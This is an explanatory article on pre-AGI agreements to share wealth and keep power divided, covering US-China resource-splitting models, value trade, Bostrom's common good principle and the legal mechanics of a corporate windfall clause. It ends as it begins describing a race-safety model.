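# Agreements made before AGI to share its wealth and keep power divided

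## What are these agreements, and what are they meant to prevent?

Advance agreements are commitments, made before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, about who will hold the wealth, resources or control it brings. AGI is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Proposals range from a company's pledge to give away part of its profits to a treaty that divides up the galaxies.

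In the simplest case, the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and each has an even chance of getting so far ahead that the other can never catch up. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives illustrative numbers: each country controls 10 units of resources today, the winner would control 10,000, and the loser would fall to 1. If the two governments agree beforehand to take 5,000 units each, neither can win everything or lose nearly everything. Both may welcome that bargain as long as neither knows who would have won. They have to agree before the race is decided because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a winner no longer has any incentive to share.

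A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The holder could be a company as well as a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a company, a country and a coalition of countries as possible first builders of AGI. The opposite condition is plural power, in which no single person, company or government can impose its will on all the others. Two blocs of very different size would count as plural power, provided that the smaller one could still refuse the larger. Either condition could follow the transition, the period in which people build AGI and it transforms the economy and the balance of power.

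### Sharing wealth and dividing power

Advance agreements are meant to prevent two different outcomes. In one, AGI makes its owners immensely rich and leaves everyone else with little. In the other, someone can give orders to everyone else. People often confuse the two, but an agreement can reduce poverty without doing anything to prevent domination.

Suppose the first company to reach AGI has promised half of its extraordinary profits to humanity, and it keeps its word. Every household on Earth gets a generous yearly payment, and poverty ends. But the company also runs the AI systems that armies, banks and courts depend on, and nobody outside its boardroom can overrule it. Wealth is widely shared, but power stays with the board, which can stop the payments whenever it likes because the recipients have no way to make it continue.

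The split between the United States and China has the opposite problem, because it keeps power in at least two hands but gives other countries nothing. It also leaves open who would be in charge within each country, so it would not prevent a few people from taking control of either one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it.

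Handing out assets instead of income sometimes fails to share wealth or keep power divided, even though it seems suited to both. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave all citizens equal vouchers, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth.

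### Who promises what to whom

That paper sorts early deals by what the parties are unsure about. In the split between two great powers, they are unsure who will get the larger share. In other deals, the parties are unsure how much there will be in total. A cautious person could agree to give up some of her gains if governments auction off stars or sunlight, and in return a less cautious partner would guarantee her a minimum if no such windfall comes. In a third group, the parties are unsure about moral or theoretical questions. For example, two people might agree that one will pay the other if AI systems conclude, after extensive reflection, that there are objective moral facts.

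Individuals who make such deals can at least turn to arbitrators and courts, though most common-law courts will not let people sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. For the larger promises made by companies and states, it is more useful to ask who is promising and who could hold them to it. The best-known corporate version is the windfall clause, which binds a company to give away a set part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposed it for AI firms, and the Future of Humanity Institute version of the text sets a rough threshold of annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product. For states, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines "star credits", equal and tradeable claims to stars that the United States would give to each of its citizens.

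| Who promises | What they promise | To whom | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, through a windfall clause | Income: part of any extraordinarily large profits | Humanity broadly | Courts, while they can still compel the company |
| A company or state that has advanced AI | Access: AI services or computing power | People and countries that do not build it | Only the provider, unless a contract or treaty binds it |
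| One state, through star credits | Assets: an equal claim to stars for each person | Its own citizens | The state's own courts |
| Two rival states | Control: fixed shares of all future resources | Each other | No higher authority; only retaliation, or an enforcer that they build themselves |
| Several states in a joint project | Control: a say in how the AGI develops and acts | The members | The members, through joint ownership |
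| All states, by treaty | Income: any output above a very high share of the world total | Everyone, evenly | The other signatories |

Enforcement tends to get weaker down the table, and it is weakest for the largest promises. A court can compel a company only while the state behind the court is stronger than the company, and no court can enforce an agreement between two great powers.

Actual diplomacy is nowhere near a division of resources, and the US-China talks described here do not address who would own or control what after AGI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The plans, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), are to exchange practices for testing advanced models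 before release and to open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the alert channel was not yet working in mid-November. After the two presidents met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this.

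### Why it might matter that several parties still hold something

Most people need no argument for sharing wealth, but dividing power is harder to justify to someone who thinks a single ruler could be both wise and generous. The usual reply is that the ruler may be neither, and that people would have nowhere else to go. *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) adds a less familiar reason based on value trade, in which groups with different moral aims each give up what they value less for what they value more.

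The case for dividing power starts from the premise that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value that humanity could achieve. A single party with all the power would have to find that range by itself and want to reach it, but if several parties hold power, they can trade, and none of them needs to be right about everything. Suppose that most people want a flourishing society of a recognisable kind, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards, and the small group could get there from a far smaller starting share of resources, because it wants distant galaxies that the majority hardly cares about. Similarly, a minority that worries about the welfare of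 digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating them well, if the majority would give up little by doing so.

All of this assumes that the minority has something to offer. A group with no resources, votes or territory cannot trade, even if satisfying its wishes would take few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count concentrated power among the blockers of a very good future. When fewer people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view.

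The number of holders also matters. A calculation in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that a world split between two superpowers would still allow value trade but may forgo most of its potential gains. In the example, Ava believes that resources would do a hundred times as much good if a certain moral theory is true, and she gives it a 10% chance. Ben values resources equally whether or not it is true. Each will hold 50 units either way. Ben trades Ava the 50 units he would have if the theory is true for 6 of the units she would have if it is false. His expected holding rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040 on her own scale. She cannot do much better than this because Ben has nothing left to sell her. In a large market of people who mostly do not share her concern, the same formula lets her do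 about nine times as much good as she could without trade.

Trade also benefits some views less than others. People who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom might agree on a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Two groups that worship different deities have much less to offer each other, although their outlooks are closer. Trade helps least when every view holds that more resources are always proportionally better and each has its own exact idea of the best use. No compromise is then likely to be better than each group keeping what it has, and the size of each group's initial share becomes decisive.

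The strength of this argument depends on whether moral reflection makes people converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator, with superintelligent advice, would have a good chance of working out what is best and then doing it. If those readers are right, value trade gives little reason to keep power divided, though the ordinary fear of tyranny remains. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they are right. People may seem to agree about morality now only because nobody has reflected very far, just as two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. A ruler might also learn what morality demands and not care to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to have the stronger case, but it rests on philosophical argument about a situation that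 nobody has observed.

Dividing power also creates a danger, because parties who can bargain can also extort one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice threatens to mistreat animals on a large scale unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. On moral views that give bad things more weight than good ones, even a small fraction of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them freely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into the problem and are unsure whether any legal system that reliably stopped such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides.

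Their other caveat is that majority rule in a world with many power-holders can let the majority ban activities that it does not especially value but that a minority values above everything else. In the earlier example, the galaxies would be no use to the small group if a vote could forbid what the group wanted to do there. Value trade therefore depends on people having holdings that the majority cannot control, and giving everyone a vote does not ensure this.

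### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the builders of AI should settle in advance whom it will serve, so that nobody has to fight over it, goes back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what was then the Singularity Institute, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who could build such a machine and honestly feared getting it wrong, and what advice they would give him. Neither could persuade the other to build a machine that served only the other's enemies, so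 the best each could ask was that it take everybody into account. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know whether careful projects that reasoned this way would still have something to fight over.

Under his plan, one system acts for everyone, so rivals have no prize to win and no share to bargain with. It would also be hard to build, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves it for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post that introduces Forethought's 2026 paper, has since proposed a version of the idea in which the United States and China jointly build a single "consensus" superintelligence. The commenter concedes that this is far outside current political debate.

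The proposal to share the wealth comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could satisfy it by distributing profits as usual up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and giving everything above that to all of humanity. Similarly, if one state's output ever exceeded, say, 90% of the world's, the excess would be shared evenly among everyone. The forum entry *Windfall Clause* cites this passage and a 2020 report in which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the proposal for firms. Bostrom thought signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling. He wanted the principle to begin as a voluntary moral commitment and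 later become law and treaty, with specific requirements that outsiders could verify. He wrote that widespread adoption would give humanity a valuable guarantee, insofar as people could trust the commitments.

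## Why divide the future before anyone knows who will win?

Rivals can agree to share a prize only while each of them might still lose it, much as a homeowner and an insurer can make a deal before lightning hits the house but not after. An appendix to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* uses a small mathematical model of the United States and China example to calculate how much the two countries could gain from an agreement. Changing the model's assumptions one at a time shows when they would gain nothing.

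### What a chance of winning is worth

If the two countries never reach a deal, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage with probability p, and China gains it with probability 1 − p. The winner still gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and both governments agree on p.

The paper measures how much a government values its resources, which economists call utility, as the base-10 logarithm of those resources. Utility therefore rises by one whenever resources grow tenfold. 1 unit gives a utility of 0, 100 units give 2, and 10,000 give 4. A government with these preferences is very averse to risk. Doubling its resources from 5,000 to 10,000 would raise its utility by only 0.3, while falling from 5,000 to 1 would lower it by 3.7.

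Without a deal, the United States has probability p of a utility of 4 and otherwise gets 0, so its expected utility is 4p. China's is 4(1 − p). The next step is to find the guaranteed holding that each government would value as much as this gamble, which is its certainty equivalent. Reversing the logarithm gives:

- United States: 10^(4p)
- China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each country's certainty equivalent is 10^2, or 100 units. A place in the race brings each country about 5,000 units on average, but each would trade it for any guarantee above 100. Giving both countries their certainty equivalents leaves a surplus of 9,800 of the 10,000 units.

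| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units and a utility of about 3.7. Racing gives the United States an expected utility of 4p, where p is its chance of winning, so it prefers an even split as long as that chance is below about 92%. The same holds for China, so both would accept an even split whenever the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. At 99%, the United States would insist on at least 91% of the total, and China would accept as little as about 0.01%.

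At even odds, both sides do better under any split from 1–99 to 99–1 than by racing. The model doesn't determine which of these splits they would choose, so they still have a lot to argue about while the race continues.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the odds are even today, and that within a year a breakthrough, equally likely to favor either side, will give one of them a 90% chance of winning. Whichever side it favors, waiting the year is certain to lower the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016.

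Even when one side is already ahead and the odds could move back towards even, waiting lowers the surplus on average. Suppose America's chance of winning, p, is 80%, which gives a surplus of 8,409, and that a year later it is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The surplus would then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. The average falls because a step towards certainty lowers the surplus more than an equal step towards even odds raises it. The surplus is a concave function of p, meaning that its curve bends downwards everywhere when plotted against p.

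The argument also depends on p having no predictable drift. If both governments expected the American chance to rise from 80% to 85%, they would already put it at 85%. A quantity whose best forecast is always its present value is a martingale, and the expected value of a concave function of a martingale cannot rise over time. On these assumptions, the expected surplus is largest today, whatever the current odds.

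The stronger side may still want to delay an agreement. Suppose the two sides would always split the surplus equally, so that each gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. At 80%, the United States would get 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait a year, the United States will get either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. Because it dislikes risk, the United States values that prospect at a guaranteed 6,091, which is still more than it would get now. Waiting is worth only 3,759 to China, less than the 4,211 it would get now, so China would rather agree immediately.

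China can pay the United States to settle now. If it hands over another 359 units today, the United States has 6,148 for certain, the same as its average result from waiting. China keeps 3,852, and both sides are better off than if they waited. Such a payment is always possible in the model because the two shares add up to 10,000 whenever the deal is made, and a party that dislikes risk prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average.

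In these figures, the fall in the surplus also overstates how much the governments lose by delaying. The surplus is the gain from a deal over racing to the end, but two governments that wait a year can still settle afterwards. In the case that begins at even odds, each would get 5,000 units by settling now, or either 6,989 or 3,011 by settling a year later. Each would value that gamble as much as a guaranteed 4,587 units, so each loses about 413 by waiting, although the surplus falls by 3,784. The better reason to hurry is that someone might win during the year, before either government knew that the race was nearly over.

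### When the gains shrink or vanish

The model's results depend almost entirely on how much governments dislike risk. The next table keeps the odds even and the prize the same, and varies only how utility depends on resources. The last column gives the highest chance of winning that each side could give itself and still accept half the prize.

| Utility grows with | Guaranteed amount worth the gamble | Surplus | Both accept half up to |
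|---|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of resources | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
| The square root of resources | 2,550 | 4,900 | 70% |
| Resources themselves | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |
| The square of resources | 7,071 | None: 4,142 too few | 25% |

When utility is proportional to resources, a guaranteed half and an even chance of everything are equally good, so neither side has a reason to sign. A surplus reappears if the contest would destroy part of the prize. If it destroyed a fifth, the winner would get 8,000 units and the two certainty equivalents would add up to about 8,000, leaving 2,000 to share. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes a similar argument, showing that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. But this surplus is the same size at every value of p, so it gives the two sides a reason to settle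 but no reason to settle early.

A logarithm is a reasonable guess at how a government that wants its people to live well would value resources. A country with 5,000 units would have 500 times its present resources, and it is hard to see what another 5,000 would add. The logarithm fits rulers who want to be supreme less well. For them, half the universe may be worth little more than defeat if an equal rival holds the other half, and no division would tempt them. Nobody has measured which description fits the American or Chinese government, so the surplus of 9,800 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

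The two governments can disagree about the odds and still make a deal. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, which leaves 2,038 to share. Above about 92.5%, the demands add up to more than 10,000 and no split satisfies both. The limit is this high because the example uses logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, a deal becomes impossible once each side puts its own chance above about 70%.

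Real governments could well be that far apart. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. A critic replies in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that China may not expect to lose. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and doubts that a rising and confident power would accept such an invasive deal to avoid a defeat it does not foresee. One of the scenario's writers answered that whichever party is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, which agrees with the model, but that party has to know it is falling behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that China could have an accurate picture of American AI development and still fail to foresee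 its consequences.

Governments also have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Fearon names this combination as one of only two things that can keep rational states from finding a bargain. The terms that would attract one side may also repel the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

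The model also assumes that both sides keep the bargain. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that stronger parties have often broken their deals, and Powell (2006) links large, rapid shifts in power to bargaining breakdown. Still, a deal can be worth signing even if it may fail. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning the race, and China expects a broken deal to leave it with 1 unit. China would still prefer an even split to the race if it thought the United States was at least 54% likely to comply.

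The other assumption is that only two parties matter. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* defends early deals partly by arguing that they leave nobody else worse off, but in its model two governments divide everything. Other countries have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to trade for a share and no part in the negotiations. The two powers could set aside 1,000 units for the rest of the world and still keep 4,500 each, 45 times the least they would accept, but nothing in their bargaining would make them do so.

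The paper compares early deals with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before learning their place in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that such people, if they maximise expected utility, would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Two rivals at even odds are in a similar position, so they may agree on something fair to both. As the paper acknowledges, their veil is only partial, and it does not cover people who already know they will not win.

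### Compromise between people who want different things

An older argument for the gains from compromise does not depend on a dislike of risk. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each movement has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from the race.

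Tomasik then looked for things that mattered much more to one side than to the other. The ecologists might care more about the diversity of species than about the number of insects, and more about large animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side rates that outcome at 60, both do better than they would by racing. The same kind of value trade could let a majority keep the Milky Way while a minority takes the distant galaxies.

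Forethought's two powers want the same thing and gain from a deal only because they fear losing it. Tomasik's movements would gain even if neither minded risk, because they want different things. In his example, one group wants planets for their iron and another wants stars for their energy. He concedes that risk-neutral rivals gain nothing by settling if they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. An agent that valued each additional unit of resources more than the last would refuse to settle. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, someone who cared only about that value would prefer an even chance of all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half.

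Tomasik also went further than the model in choosing among the possible bargains. He used the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, they can expect 80 and 20 from the race. With the trade-off he assumed between their aims, the rule gives them 88 and 34. The stronger side gets more, as Tomasik says it always will, but in this case the weaker side gains more from settling (14, compared with 8).

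He was less eager to settle early. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small when he wrote, but he thought it might grow, and he did not want it to accept too little. He compared the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Holding out can also go wrong: Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. He added that moral opinion, unlike the stock market, does not follow a random walk, which seems to contradict the martingale in Forethought's timing argument. The two positions are compatible if both sides foresee the same trend, because their estimates of who will win already include it. But a movement has reason to wait if it expects to grow and its rivals do not expect it to.

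Tomasik's essay also contains some discouraging evidence. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control take the parts of their budgets that offset each other and give that money to a cause both support. Tomasik knew of no organisation that had arranged this. One possible reason he considered is that each side overrates its own effectiveness, or at least wants to appear to. If campaigners cannot agree on how much of one side's spending offsets the other's, governments will find it harder to agree on their chances of ruling the world.

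### Bets on the size of the total and on moral questions

The other two kinds of deal in Forethought's paper suit individuals better than states. Suppose two people bet on the size of the total. Each will hold 100 units if the economy expands into space and 10 if it does not, with even odds. One is indifferent to risk, and the other has logarithmic utility, so the gamble is worth only 31.6 guaranteed units to him. She sells him insurance by promising him 8 units in the bad case in return for 30 in the good one. Her average holding rises from 55 to 66, and his position is now worth 35.5 guaranteed units to him.

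It is hard to decide who has won a bet on a moral or theoretical question, such as Ava's trade with Ben. The paper suggests using a future AI model, from a developer both parties trust, as the judge. The parties would agree in advance on the model, the wording of the question, the date they will ask it, and the fairness tests the model must pass. The model could decide for either side or cancel the bet.

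The ninefold gain Ava could make in a large market is close to the maximum for such a bet. If she stakes everything at fair odds on a theory with a 10% chance of being true, she ends up with at most ten times her resources if it is true, even if she thinks the theory would make every unit a billion times as valuable.

### Binding people before they have reflected

People would have to make each of these deals before they have had much time to think about what they are trading. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for putting off large decisions wherever possible, because AGI could make commitments enforceable indefinitely. He would delay large-scale resource extraction and settlement in space, and suggests restrictions that might take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also wants major new laws and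 institutions to expire unless renewed, for example after 20 years or a set amount of computation, much as Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. *Why Viatopia is Important*, a forum post about his ideas, describes a more ambitious version in which a global constitutional convention is repeatedly extended as people find more questions they ought to consider first.

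The 2026 paper accepts some of this. It suggests that a first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. But an expiry date weakens the insurance. If an even split lapsed when the American chance of winning had risen to 99%, the United States could insist on 91% of everything, and China would lose its protection just when it needed it. Both governments would also know the date in advance and might race for a better position before it arrived. Intelsat's members, by contrast, could renegotiate calmly because none of them stood to lose everything in the meantime.

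Separating who owns something from what they should do with it resolves part of the disagreement. MacAskill says that humanity does not yet have the wisdom to decide how to use space resources or what rights to give AIs. A treaty could give two powers half the stars each without deciding either question, which is why the paper suggests limiting early deals to ownership. MacAskill himself supports early promises to share. He thinks China might let the United States go first if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that the United States should be willing to do this because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's model, a government with an 80% chance of getting everything would settle for as little as 16%. Deciding who owns what still requires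 a moral judgement, though. A treaty between two governments would leave out everyone else, and people might condemn it for that on later reflection.

One commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the two governments first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. If they could verify such a pause, it would also ease the conflict between making a deal early and taking time to think first. The surplus from a deal shrinks because each side's odds of winning change, not because time passes, so a pause that kept those odds steady would let both governments reflect without losing much of the surplus. If either government made progress in secret, the pressure to deal early would return.

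The objection is harder to answer for individuals. Regretting a lost bet is no reason to forbid betting, but it is worrying if someone later sees that the bet was foolish from the start. She might sell her claim to future resources because she cannot imagine wanting more than she has, and only later discover what she could have done with them. Societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for the same reason. After AGI, the mistake could also be permanent, because people may no longer be able to work to earn back what they lost. Well-connected buyers who understand what the claims are worth would have an advantage, as they did with Russia's vouchers.

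The paper's answer is to allow some deals, with safeguards. One is a test that admits only people who can show they understand what they are giving up. It would have to measure something like good judgement, and people already disagree about how strict such a test should be for euthanasia or elective surgery. Another is to widen the grounds for cancelling a deal. Courts can release someone from a contract for duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement. Early deals could include a clause that cancels them if an agreed future AI model concludes that they were unwise given what the parties could have known. The model would need to distinguish a real mistake from the regret of a party that lost out. Between great powers, such a clause would be dangerous because the side that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was a mistake.

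A cap is simpler, since nobody has to judge anyone's wisdom. The paper's example is a rule that no one may stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. But a cap gives up much of the benefit of moral bets. Under a 10% cap, Ben could sell Ava only 5 of his 50 units, and the good she expects to do would rise from 545 to about 594. Without the cap it would rise to 1,040, a gain ten times as large.

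A cap would weaken insurance between great powers far less. Suppose the United States and China have even odds of winning and agree only that the winner will hand over a tenth of its 10,000 units. Each then has an even chance of ending up with 9,000 units or 1,001, which is worth about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. Most of the protection against ruin comes from the first small share, and governments that cannot agree on half might agree on a tenth. But a country with a tenth of the world's resources may be unable to refuse any demand from a rival with nine times as much, including a demand to give the tenth back.

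## How would a windfall clause bind a company?

A windfall clause could be an ordinary contract, unlike a treaty between great powers. The 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI sketches a contract between the company and a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and use it to benefit humanity.

### What the company would owe

The payment depends on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would no longer mark exceptionally large profits if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the payment never jumps and the company always keeps more when it earns more.

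Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The table applies the GovAI report's illustrative brackets to a company whose profits reach 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
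| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe about $251 billion, or 10.5% of its profits. That is about $30 per person per year if shared equally among everyone alive. If the distributor gave it all to the poorest tenth of humanity, each would get about $300. Even a company whose profits reached 10% of world product would owe only about $260 per person. With these brackets, the clause could pay for a very large aid programme, but it could not replace most people's wages.

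The 1% rate is mainly for practice. Small early payments would make paying routine, give the distributor a reason to get organised, and help prove in court that the company meant to be bound. On 2018 figures, only the oil company Saudi Aramco would have owed anything, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world product. The most profitable technology companies now earn more than $120 billion a year before tax, so some signatories would already owe a little. A company earning $150 billion would owe $300 million.

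O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money, but sketch three kinds of organization that could distribute it. One is a fund whose experts would give grants wherever they expect the money to do the most good. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. To guard against corruption, they suggest recruiting managers from several countries, requiring more than one of them to approve each grant, and giving an outside party a contractual right to sue managers who misuse the money.

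### Why the law might allow it

American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return. The distributor could meet this condition by agreeing to set up programmes and publicise the company's generosity. Courts have also traditionally enforced promises to charities, although California and New York require that somebody has acted on the promise.

It is less obvious that directors may give away so much of their shareholders' money. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts allow charitable gifts of a "reasonable" size. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The payment in the example is slightly above that limit, and larger profits would take it much further over.

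O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs, as it would any other business decision. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but the options were reasonable at the time because nobody knew what they would be worth.

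Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to bring a challenge. If they waited to sue until the windfall arrived, they would probably be too late, and a court would hesitate to cancel the payments because that would harm an innocent distributor. The argument is plausible, but the only Delaware case on the size of corporate gifts concerned a museum, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

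### Why a company would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues use an example to quantify Bostrom's point that signing would cost a firm very little. In it, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion today, and the 1% chance reduces the expected cost to $649 million. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

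In return, the company gets goodwill as soon as it signs. It might more easily recruit researchers who care how their work is used. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made enormous profits from mining uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs, offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare, partly to head off nationalisation. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

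Signing becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. If the company in the example had a 20% chance of earning the same profits within five years, the expected cost of signing would be about $576 billion, nearly 900 times as much. The companies closest to a windfall therefore have the strongest reason to refuse. Their directors would also find the promise harder to defend in court, because they could no longer claim that it was cheap. If the only companies that signed were unlikely to earn a windfall, the clause would bring in very little money.

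### How the promise could fail

O'Keefe and colleagues list many other weaknesses and are not confident that companies should adopt the clause at all.

| What could go wrong | What it does to the promise | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes hardship, but no company earns a windfall | The clause pays almost nothing | Other policies have to cover this case |
| The company moves profits to a subsidiary or parent that did not sign | Its own profits stay below the threshold | Bind the parent and count the whole group's profits |
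| The company pays its shareholders first | The distributor finds nothing left | This is illegal if the clause is a binding debt |
| The company sells its AI to one that did not sign | The buyer's profits escape the clause | The sale price counts as profit, so selling gains shareholders nothing unless the buyer overpays |
| Investors prefer companies that did not sign | Signatories fall behind, and an unbound company may win | Pay the distributor in shares that rank behind new investors' shares |
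| Signing makes managers feel free to behave badly elsewhere | The promise buys cover for other harms | Keep up pressure from governments and the public |
| The company becomes powerful enough to defeat or corrupt the courts | Payment becomes voluntary | Choose strong courts, and give the distributor legal costs and access to the company's AI |
| The clause shares money but not control | The company still decides how to use its AI | None; they leave the question of control open |

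Counting the sale price as profit works only if the price reflects what the technology will eventually earn. A company might sell or license its work years earlier, when nobody can tell how valuable it will become. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, argues that English courts would offer the distributor little help in that case. They would usually award money for the loss but ignore any part that seemed "remote speculation", so a judge who thought a windfall far-fetched might award very little. If the buyer had acted in good faith, the court could not simply reverse the deal either.

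A company might then profit by breaking its promise. If it expected to owe $100 billion and saw a 40% chance that a court would make it pay in full, it would expect to lose $40 billion plus legal fees by refusing. The student suggests letting a panel of experts estimate the loss, or promising a special class of shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, as such shares would be. Another suggestion is for both sides to state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, though the student thinks a court would probably strike that out as a penalty. The statement would also be hard to reconcile with the Delaware argument that directors may make the promise because a windfall is so unlikely.

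### Would the clause make a race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would make companies more careful as well as share money. They added the clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

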